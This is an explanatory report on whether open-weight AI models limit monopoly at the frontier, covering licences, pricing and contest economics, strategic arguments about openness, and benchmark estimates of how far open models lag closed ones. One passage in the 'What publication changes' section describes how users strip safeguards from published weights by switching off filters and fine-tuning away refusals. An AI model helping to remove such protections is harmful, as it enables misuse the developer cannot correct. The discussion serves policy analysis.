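# Open-Weight AI Models as a Check on Monopoly at the Frontier

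## What open-weight models are and what it means for them to check a monopoly

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it without the developer's help. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service or a licensed host. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and many people argue that this is close enough to stop any company or government from monopolizing advanced AI.

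Supporters of open models have little else in common. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, says the supporters include investors protecting their other companies, scientists who need models to study, people who distrust concentrated power, and heirs of the free-software movement. Only some of them care about monopoly, and those who do often mean different things by the word.

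### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a long calculation. A computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's own numbers, called weights, and gets a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The design of the calculation, called the architecture, sets how these numbers are combined, and the weights determine the resulting probabilities. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, explained in its 2024 report on published weights that the weights get their values from training. To train a large language model, the developer runs it on trillions of text fragments, and a program adjusts the weights until the outputs fit that text.

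Training accounts for most of the cost of entry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Models some way behind the leaders can cost much less. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calculates that Meta's Llama 2 series took 3.3 million hours of chip time, or about $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024. In both cases, the trained model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

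Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. It costs money every time because it takes chips, power, and enough memory to hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, dozens of times what a gaming graphics card can hold. So most people who use a large open-weight model do so through a host instead of downloading it. A host is a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access to them. Kapoor and colleagues give Together and Amazon Bedrock as examples.

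Moonshot's experience in July 2026 shows why the distinction matters. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It also planned to publish the weights within days, which would let other organisations serve the model on their own machines.

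Closed models differ in how much access they give outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use at all; an image generator available only through its maker's application; Claude 4, which customers could build into their own software; and GPT-5, which they could also train further on their own examples. In each case the developer keeps the weights and can monitor use, alter the model or stop serving it.

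### Open weights and open source

Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has one for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. To make those freedoms usable in practice, it also requires developers to provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

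Very few prominent models come close to this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data information the definition requires. Lambert names Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as fully open models, but they are used mainly in research.

Some licences narrow the freedom further. DeepSeek publishes under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open instead require a separate agreement from companies that sell inference once their revenue passes $20 million, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, requires a security review from companies above $10 billion. Lambert adds that courts have not tested much of this. Hobbyists can ignore such clauses, and hostile states certainly will, but the large hosts that would have to provide the competition cannot.

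The missing data and code also matter for monopoly when a developer abandons its model. If a company abandons an open-source program, its users have everything they need to continue developing it. Users of an abandoned open-weight model can keep running and modifying it, but they cannot rebuild it, and they need someone to pay for another large training run to get a much stronger base model (a general model trained from scratch).

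### What publication changes

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional". The claim has some credibility because Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Download sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has a copy can pass it on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

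Publishing the weights also lets anyone adapt the model. They can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples), store its weights at lower precision to fit it on cheaper machines, or merge it with another model. NTIA judged that adapting a model typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and expected the difference to grow.

The same access lets users defeat safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Filters outside the model are trivial to switch off, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Users can also train out refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens these refusals by accident. The developer usually will not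 find out and cannot fix copies already in circulation. Researchers are working on models that resist tampering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their effectiveness against real attacks as uncertain.

These facts, which safety researchers list as dangers, are also why anyone thinks open weights could check a monopoly. A supplier has power over its customers because it can raise the price, change the rules or cut them off. A developer that publishes a model under a permissive licence gives up nearly all of that power over the model's users. The Singapore document states that open-weight models distribute power and reduce single points of failure, but also that they have more potential for misuse.

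### Frontier and lag

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. Outsiders can observe only the public frontier, which is the highest capability among released models. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. An open-weight model's lag at release is the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a common index of benchmarks and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The lag then grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model replaces that model.

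This method measures the lag from the closed model's release. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and any such period would have to be added to the lag. The lag also varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives different estimates for general ability, hacking and visual reasoning.

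At the start of December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in Raschka's comparison, and Amazon's Ergo led those made in the United States. Both were some months behind the public frontier, led by Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.2.

Governments are interested in the same lag for a different reason. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* advised US officials to track it as part of deciding whether to restrict open models. A short lag is good news for someone worried about monopoly, but it leaves less time to prepare for misuse.

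### Two senses of monopoly

Strictly, a monopoly is a market with one seller, and the frontier has several. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, counted four substantive providers of closed models in its review of 2025. People fear that one of them, or a government backing one of them, will end up without effective rivals.

The first is about market power, the ability to set prices and terms without losing customers. Terms include who may buy, what the model will refuse to do, and how long a given version stays available. Kapoor and colleagues stress that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, and that such developers regularly retire models that other people's research depends on. They expect published weights to increase competition among firms that build products on top of AI, but not to do much about concentration in chips and computing. A business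 that no longer depends on a model developer may therefore still depend on a cloud provider.

The second version concerns exclusive capability, meaning an ability that one actor has and nobody else can obtain in time for it to matter. Price has little to do with this, since the holder may prefer not to sell. Examples would be an AI that finds ways into everybody else's computer networks, or one that speeds up its owner's AI research enough to keep extending the owner's lead. A government could hold such a capability as easily as a company.

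The two versions are easy to confuse, but evidence that open-weight models limit what the leader can charge can be nearly useless for judging whether they stop it from having a capability to itself. Suppose an open-weight model matches a new closed model after half a year. A law firm that wants summaries of contracts can wait, or make do with last year's model, so the leader cannot charge much for summaries. But for that half year, only the leader has the new capability. If the capability is writing better advertisements, hardly anyone outside the industry needs to care. If it is breaking into networks, half a year may be long enough to gain a lasting advantage, because an intruder who has got in can stay after others catch up.

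If three closed developers were equally capable and had no open-weight rival, none would have an exclusive capability, but all three might still charge high prices and impose similar rules. Open weights are therefore not the only possible check on monopoly. Where closed developers already compete hard, open-weight models deserve credit only for what they add.

### The claim as five conditions

For open-weight models to check a monopoly in either sense, five things have to be true at once: someone keeps releasing strong models, they arrive soon enough, people other than the leader can run them, a trailing model is good enough for the purpose, and all of this stays true as capabilities grow. Each could be likely and the whole still doubtful. Five independent conditions with an 80 per cent chance apiece would all hold only about a third of the time. (These are not independent, since a halt in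 releases would also lengthen the lag, so the figure is an illustration and nothing more.)

A small number of companies choose to release open-weight models, and nothing obliges them to continue. Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish Kimi K3, since other companies' computers could bring the model to more users than its own could, but such reasons can disappear. The evidence on whether releases will continue comes from market data on who trains base models, what firms and governments say and do about openness, the laws that might forbid it, and the long record of companies giving away software.

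How quickly followers must catch up to check a monopoly depends on what the leader could do in the meantime. Benchmark records show the general lag, and controlled tests can measure it for particular dangerous skills. Experiments on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, provide evidence on whether followers can catch up faster.

Fewer people can run the largest open-weight models than the word "open" suggests. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. They conclude that misuse at the frontier is mostly a risk from well-resourced actors. If they are right, open weights at the frontier also give power mostly to those actors. NTIA also noted that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal orders have more effect than on scattered private copies.

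The check can work even if not everyone can run a model. A handful of independent hosts might be enough to hold prices down, but a government afraid of being cut off also needs chips on its own territory. Hugging Face (2026) describes running models on domestic hardware as a way to rely less on foreign suppliers. Usage data and surveys can show who runs these models, and reports of customers who lost access to a closed model can show whether they had an alternative.

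Whether a trailing model is good enough depends on the task. Interconnects describes a market in which the best closed models keep making more valuable work possible, while open models make already possible work cheaper. Mozilla found that open models matched or beat closed ones at building web interfaces but were clearly behind in professional knowledge work. For tasks like these, a model is good enough if it does the job, and customers' choices and spending are decent evidence of whether it does. In a contest, the model also has to be good enough against an opponent, so a defender may lose with a model that would have been excellent a year ago. Judging whether a model is good enough for a contest requires testing trailing models on problems the leading ones can already solve.

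The last condition is about the future, so nobody can observe it directly. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term course of open models as a question of economics more than of ability. It also raises a technical concern, suggesting that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from users. Kapoor and colleagues had already noted that developers of open models generally do not see such feedback. Economic theory and the history of open-source software offer some guidance by analogy.

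Decisions about dangerous capabilities may be more informative, because there the conditions for checking a monopoly start to conflict. To check an exclusive capability in hacking or biology, an open-weight model would need much of that capability itself. Its developer would then have the strongest reason yet to keep the weights private, and its government would have the strongest reason to require this.

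## What economic and strategic theory predicts

A trailing model can limit a leader because customers can switch to it or because rivals can use it against the leader. Theory gives considerably more reason to expect a check from customers than from rivals.

### The price ceiling

When several hosts serve the same open-weight model, they undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of serving it, because customers can switch to another host running identical weights. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The company with the best model can charge more than the hosts, but only by as much as buyers value its advantage over the open model.

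Say an answer from the leader's model is worth $10 to a buyer. An answer from the open model is worth $8 and costs $0.50 to serve, so a buyer who uses it comes out $7.50 ahead. The leader's model has to leave the buyer at least as well off, so the leader can charge at most $2.50. In general, the leader can charge at most the open model's serving cost plus the difference in value between the two answers.

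If the open model cannot do the task at all, its answer is worth nothing and the ceiling goes back to $10. This can happen even when the two models are close on benchmarks. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that language models often cross thresholds where a little more training takes them from useless to useful at some task. They expect the biggest spenders to face less competition in the new ability, or even to have a full monopoly, until others catch up.

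A leader that has to post a single price must choose between a low price that keeps buyers who have a substitute and a high price that only buyers without one will pay. Suppose there are 100 buyers and each costs the leader $0.50 to serve. If ten of them have no substitute, the leader makes a profit of $200 by charging everyone $2.50 and only $95 by charging those ten $10. If thirty have no substitute, charging $10 brings in a profit of $285, so the leader raises its price and leaves the other seventy to the open model. Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected roughly this kind of market in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, with a few firms setting the price of the best models and the rest competing for the remaining demand.

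Large price differences are compatible with all this. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer who put the price of an hour's coding help at about $10 with a leading US model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek. If that is right, the people still paying $10 either think the US model is worth at least $9.50 an hour more to them, find it hard to switch, or haven't looked at alternatives.

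Switching can be hard because a company that builds a product on one model learns its quirks, and some of that knowledge is useless with another model. If switching to the open model costs a buyer the equivalent of $1 an answer, the most the leader can charge per answer rises from $2.50 to $3.50.

The calculation also assumes that the leader wants to sell to its rivals. A price ceiling doesn't help a rival that is refused access, and *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model of AI suppliers that compete with their own customers, notes that such a supplier can choose which class of model its rivals may use.

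### Contests

When two sides want something that only one can have, a side that is good enough for the task can still lose to a better one. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) gives a standard formula for this, called the Tullock contest, in which a side with strength a beats a side with strength b with probability a^r/(a^r + b^r). The exponent r sets how much relative strength matters. A side that is twice as strong wins 67 per cent of the time at r = 1 and 97 per cent at r = 5. A side that is only 10 per cent stronger wins 52 per cent of the time at r = 1 and 87 per cent at r = 20.

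*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls r the "technology parameter" and uses war as an example, with a high r for conventional war and a low r for guerrilla war. Guerrillas can choose where to fight and can survive a defeat, so the stronger army's advantage matters less. More generally, r is low when luck or local knowledge matters and when the loser can try again. Sometimes the sides can split the prize, as *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) observes of market competition. The formula then gives each side's share instead of its chance of winning everything.

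The value of r is high when a small lead is enough to win the whole prize. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader reaches an opportunity before anyone else. The value of r is also high when many small rounds together decide the result. A side with a 67 per cent chance of winning each round will win most of 25 rounds about 96 per cent of the time.

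Strength also depends on how many chips each side has, as well as on the quality of its model. Someone with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model, so publishing weights equalizes only part of what decides a contest.

How much a trailing model helps therefore depends on the kind of power at stake:

- **Bargaining.** A customer negotiating with a supplier needs a tolerable fallback, and last year's model may do. The price ceiling covers this case.
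- **Independence.** A government that wants its hospitals to keep working after a foreign supplier cuts them off is not in a contest. It needs a model good enough for the hospitals and chips to run it on, however much better the leader's model is.
- **Defence.** Here the model has to be good enough against a particular attacker. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory that decides when attackers and defenders each get a new model, and finds that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between them and not on their shared level. Giving both sides the same model at once leaves the defender no safer, while early access for the defender opens a protective gap. A trailing open model may therefore be decent protection against criminals who have nothing better, and poor protection against the leader.
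- **A decisive first move.** If the leader could break into its rivals' networks before they had time to repair them, r would be very high. A trailing model would be a check only if it arrived before the move.

### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

Falling training costs do not necessarily let followers catch up, according to a model by Pilz and colleagues. In their model, the number of computing operations a developer can buy depends on its budget and the price of chips. The quality of the AI model it trains depends on the number of operations and the efficiency of the algorithms. Chips and algorithms both improve, so any given budget buys a better AI model each year.

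The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance, and the largest budget still buys the best. Pilz and colleagues follow an imaginary "Capability X" through four dates. Nobody has it at the first date. The largest investor has it by the second, a medium-sized company by the third, and an individual by the fourth. By then the largest investor has moved well beyond X.

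That example assumes constant budgets and equal efficiency gains for everyone. In practice, the paper predicts that leaders will pull further ahead because they raise their spending faster and keep their discoveries secret. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

The gap does close where extra performance stops being useful. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and nobody pays much for a slightly better digit reader. In the price model, the two answers are then worth the same, so the leader can charge no more than the serving cost.

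Open weights speed up the access effect because recipients get the model without paying to train it. A release gives everyone who can run the model the same capability at once, but going beyond that level still requires someone to pay for the next training run.

### Natural monopoly at the frontier

Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several can. Training is a huge one-time cost, while serving another customer costs little, so a firm's average cost falls as it grows. One general model can also serve many industries. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where chips are cheaper and expertise is less scarce. They were arguing partly against a leaked memo by a Google engineer, which claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage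 over open-source developers.

Their argument depends on whether development costs grow faster than the money available to cover them. If developers together have $20 billion left from customers' payments after the cost of running their models, and a competitive model costs $4 billion to develop, the market can support five developers. If the $20 billion doubles while the development cost triples, it can support only three. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of the earlier paper, said it was unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

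The revision also described a very different market. GPT-4 had been well ahead in 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4, some of them open. The top model would beat the second in only about 55 per cent of users' comparisons, and prices barely covered running costs. If a second closed model in the earlier example is worth $9.50 an answer and its maker sells it at its cost of $0.50, the leader can charge at most $1, and the open model worth $8 does not lower that limit. Korinek and Vipra kept their warning, because digital platforms had also gone through years of loss-making competition before one or a few firms took each market.

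Later evidence has mostly gone against the monopoly prediction. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration in the market for language-model answers fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized firms to five. The index is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The paper also reports that each major open release led closed competitors to cut prices.

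Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found a somewhat different mechanism on OpenRouter, a marketplace where buyers can switch models very easily. The price of a given level of capability fell by about 70 per cent a year because new models arrived, not because sellers cut the prices of old ones. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks, and newer models from rival firms took four fifths of the lost share. Those rivals included closed developers, so this is better evidence for competition in general than for open weights in particular.

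### Models of the decision to release

Open-weight models cap prices only as long as somebody keeps publishing good ones. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes a developer that, by opening its model, trades revenue from the specialists who build on it for a better reputation. If reputation is worth little, the developer has no reason to stay open.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, let a developer choose both its fee and its degree of openness, knowing that a rival will arrive later. (Openness here includes documentation, tools and rights as well as weights.) More openness makes the developer's own model easier to adapt now, but also makes it easier to move to the rival's. The best choice depends on how much customers' experience ties them to the model:

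- If the tie is weak, the developer opens fully, charges a high fee and lets customers leave later.
- If it is stronger, the developer keeps the high fee and restricts openness to make leaving harder.
- If it is very strong, the developer cuts its fee and opens up part of the way, because experience will keep customers from leaving.

A developer may therefore make its model more open in order to keep customers, so greater openness does not always mean that it has given up power over them. A law requiring full openness can also reduce the number of people who adapt the model, because a developer that can no longer expect to keep its customers may raise its fee immediately. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap, and find that it can disappear if customers' experience carries over to other models.

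*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from a finished AI model that could help both attackers and defenders. Withholding it delays only those who have no other way to get something similar, such as stealing the weights, distilling the model or using a foreign release. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of having a substitute after one year is 61 per cent for these attackers and 50 per cent for the defenders. Releasing the AI model at the start would therefore have raised the chance of having the capability at that date by 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. For amateur attackers with no other route, it would have added nearly the full capability.

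A monopoly on an AI capability can exclude some people and not others. The owner of a closed model may have little lasting advantage over a state with good spies but a large one over a small hospital. Open weights most help those with the fewest alternatives, including petty criminals.

### Bostrom on openness

The best-known strategic analysis, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), predates the current language models. Bostrom mostly used "openness" to mean the prompt publication of code, algorithms and research, not trained weights. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race between them gets closer. Bostrom thought this would make a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits of advanced AI, and considered that an advantage of openness.

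A developer with a narrow lead could lose it by pausing for safety work. If making a finished system safe takes six more months, a developer that is a year ahead can do the work, but one that is a month ahead would lose its lead to a less careful competitor. The same problem arises if the safe version is slower or weaker. Bostrom judged that a closer race appeared, on balance, to raise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster).

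Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check, since AIs built from the same code might share the same flaw. This concern applies directly to open-weight models, because many of them are derived from the same base models. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

Openness also would not necessarily spread power evenly. If computing power is the bottleneck, sharing algorithms favours those who are already rich. If the last missing piece is an idea, a small group could add it to everyone else's published work and win. Bostrom also noted that a developer has not made a credible commitment to share advanced AI if it is open now but free to close later. Weights that have been published remain available, but the developer may not publish those of its next model.

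Safety researchers disagreed about this from the start. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create human-level AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a result that gives Bostrom's side some support. Participants often chose unsafe development even when the private risk was at its highest setting. It is unclear how closely players in a game resemble AI companies.

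Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about an ideal form of open source, in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can get ahead, so there is no prize for speed. Each laboratory's research also advances all the others, so each bears all of the danger it adds. In Gan's calibration, this kind of openness lengthens the most dangerous period of development from 18 months, with three laboratories racing, to 69 months.

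Bostrom and Gan differ because Bostrom's close race still has a winner, whereas nobody can win in Gan's ideal case. Gan acknowledges that real releases arrive late and omit private research, and finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder. Current open-weight releases look more like Bostrom's close race because they keep followers near the leader without giving them everything the leader knows.

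### Can a lead compound?

The most serious objection to relying on followers is that AI might speed up AI research. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, in which a laboratory with better models, released or not, makes faster progress on its next one.

The leader's relative lead grows only if AI's help with research outpaces the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Suppose each developer's capability A grows at the rate A^k, where k reflects both effects, and the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1. With k = 0.5, the leader is only 1.14 times as capable after ten units of time. With k = 1, it stays twice as capable. With k = 1.5, it is nearly six times as capable after one unit, and the ratio is still rising.

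In all three cases the follower repeats the leader's path after the same delay. A steady delay is less reassuring than it sounds, because the gap in capability can still grow. Gan's calibration uses a capability scale from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A rival that repeated this path exactly six months later would be 0.1 behind when it started from 0 and 0.7 behind when the leader reached 1.

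*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes calendar lag from catch-up time. Calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. A follower that progresses slowly can have a short calendar lag but a long catch-up time.

Diminishing returns are one of several reasons to doubt that leads will compound like this. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress, so a follower with a quarter of the leader's chips would move at half the leader's speed when the two are equally capable. Korinek and Vipra cite a similar result for data by the economist Joshua Gans (not the same person as Gan), who found that learning from users can favour the firm that is behind if the value of extra data falls fast enough.

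Secrets also leak through staff who change employers and spies who steal weights, as Pilz and colleagues mention. In Commey's model, the rates at which independent routes succeed add up. If theft would succeed once in four years on average and distillation once in two, a follower trying both would wait an average of 16 months for one to succeed.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader, which stops if the follower overtakes. Copying can therefore keep a follower close, but the follower needs its own research to get ahead. Open weights also help with that research, because followers can use the best published model as an assistant.

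These arguments are fairly persuasive if feedback is slow or moderate, but weaker if it is fast. Stolen or copied methods take time to put to use, and a short delay matters a great deal in the last months of Gan's scenario.

### What models without data cannot settle

The conclusions of these models depend heavily on assumed numbers. Commey compared four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, and found that each was best under some assumptions. How often each was best depended strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Gan's 18-month period comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that period is shorter than about 13 months, Gan's model cannot reproduce the assumed speed of racing.

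The simpler models have the same problem. The contest formula does not give r for a cyberattack, and the growth equation does not give k for AI research. The price model depends on how much each answer is worth to each buyer, which benchmark scores do not measure. If an open model trails by a few points, the most the leader can charge could be $2.50 or $10, depending on whether the open model can do the buyer's task.

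## Benchmark records of the lag

Published estimates of the lag in 2026 run from about six weeks to ten months, and estimates for the same model can differ threefold. Most of the spread comes from how people measure it: which tests they combine, how they treat a near-tie, which day they pick, and whether developers could have trained on the test.

### How Epoch AI computes the lag

No single benchmark can track the lag for years, because a test that every model fails one year is often too easy two years later. Epoch AI therefore combines scores from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places all models on one scale. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains the statistics, which resemble those of exam design, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Each benchmark has a difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent, and a slope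 s, which sets how sharply scores rise around that point. A model of capability C should then score 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))). A program finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores together. A model can therefore be rated without a score on every benchmark, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each benchmark counts.

In May 2026 Epoch AI used the index to compute a lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May:

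1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available on that day.
2. Go back through the history of the frontier and find the last date on which the best model was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
3. Count the days since that date.
4. Average the counts over the whole period.

Epoch decides what counts as significantly better by repeatedly drawing benchmark results at random from its collection and refitting the index each time. It treats an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these trials.

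This rule favors followers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on the scores alone Kimi was at least five months behind. But each score is uncertain by several points. If Kimi scores higher in just one trial in twenty, Epoch counts the two as level and measures the lag from a later closed model instead.

Open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average rose to six months. The best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 ECI points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11.

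Six months is probably a better estimate than four of how long ago closed models were where open ones are now. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At the pace scaling01 estimates for OpenAI, 14.3 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. The four-month figure is how far back one has to go before noise in the scores makes a tie plausible.

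An earlier study by Epoch AI, from October 2025, covered the period since January 2023 and estimated a lag of 3.5 months (90 per cent interval 1.1 to 5.3) and a gap of 7 points (interval 0 to 14). It treated near-ties just as leniently, but averaged over capability levels instead of days. Four months is well within the interval for the lag, so the two studies give no real evidence that the lag grew between them.

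### Release days and ordinary days

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, according to Raschka. By 3 December, no better open-weight model had come out, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Raschka makes no allowance for noise in the scores, so these figures are more comparable to Epoch's six-month estimate than to its four-month one.

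Measuring the lag only on release days understates it for most of the year. Suppose a new best open-weight model comes out every 120 days, and each is 64 days behind the frontier when it is released. The lag then grows to 184 days just before the next release and averages 124 days (in general, the release-day lag plus half the time between releases). Epoch's daily average includes the time between releases. The peak may matter most to someone worried about exclusive capability, since the leading developer can choose when to act.

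Raschka's figures for earlier releases follow no obvious trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

### One model, three lags

Kimi K3 shows how much depends on the index. Scaling01 compared it with US models just after Moonshot announced it, and got a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A preliminary ECI score gave 4.4 to 5.3 months. Raschka's 95 days comes from a third scale, the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. (Raschka also counts to the day the weights came out, which was later than the announcement.)

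Scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index by weight. Kimi K3 is very good at those, but on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Scaling01 concludes that the ECI is the better measure of general ability, and that the Intelligence Index measures everyday usefulness.

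The shorter lag on everyday work and the longer lag on the hardest tasks can both matter for monopoly. Customers mostly pay for everyday usefulness, so the shorter lag may be the right one for judging market power. But an exclusive capability is more likely to involve the hardest tasks, which carry less weight in an index of everyday work.

Old models are even harder to place. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was 9.8 months behind, level with Claude 3 Opus. But on the ECI scores that Epoch published in October 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was more than five points above Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models to beat it had come out only three and a half months before it. The 9.8-month figure comes from applying the 2026 version of the Intelligence Index to every older model. Its tests are meant to be hard for current models,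 so early models score low and their order is partly luck.

In June 2026, Dborin (2026) used a trend line in *Prediction* to project that the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date, though on the sister index. Dborin did not trust the projection and repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmark datasets from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across them had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags had grown moderately.

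The lag varies widely between abilities, so any single figure for it is an average. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of computer terminal work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's closed model Sol. On a test of professional knowledge work, Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means that graders would prefer Fable's answer about 63 per cent of the time. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens (word fragments), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41. Developers ran many of Mozilla's tests on their own models, so the near-ties are somewhat suspect.

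### Public and private tests

If a benchmark's questions are public, a developer can train on them, accidentally or deliberately, or build thousands of practice tasks that closely resemble them. Epoch gives this as a reason its estimate of the lag may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

In 2026, researchers measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, they set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, and each counts as a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such crossings, the researchers estimated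 a current lag of four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

Training on the tests may not explain all of that difference. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the private group partly measures a different ability. People who run private tests also tend to use outside hosts that promise not to keep the questions, and a host with a faulty setup can lower an open model's score. Some closed developers may have had an advantage, because OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, which the researchers counted as private. Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so the researchers had to judge which crossings to accept, and an AI model made the first round of judgements.

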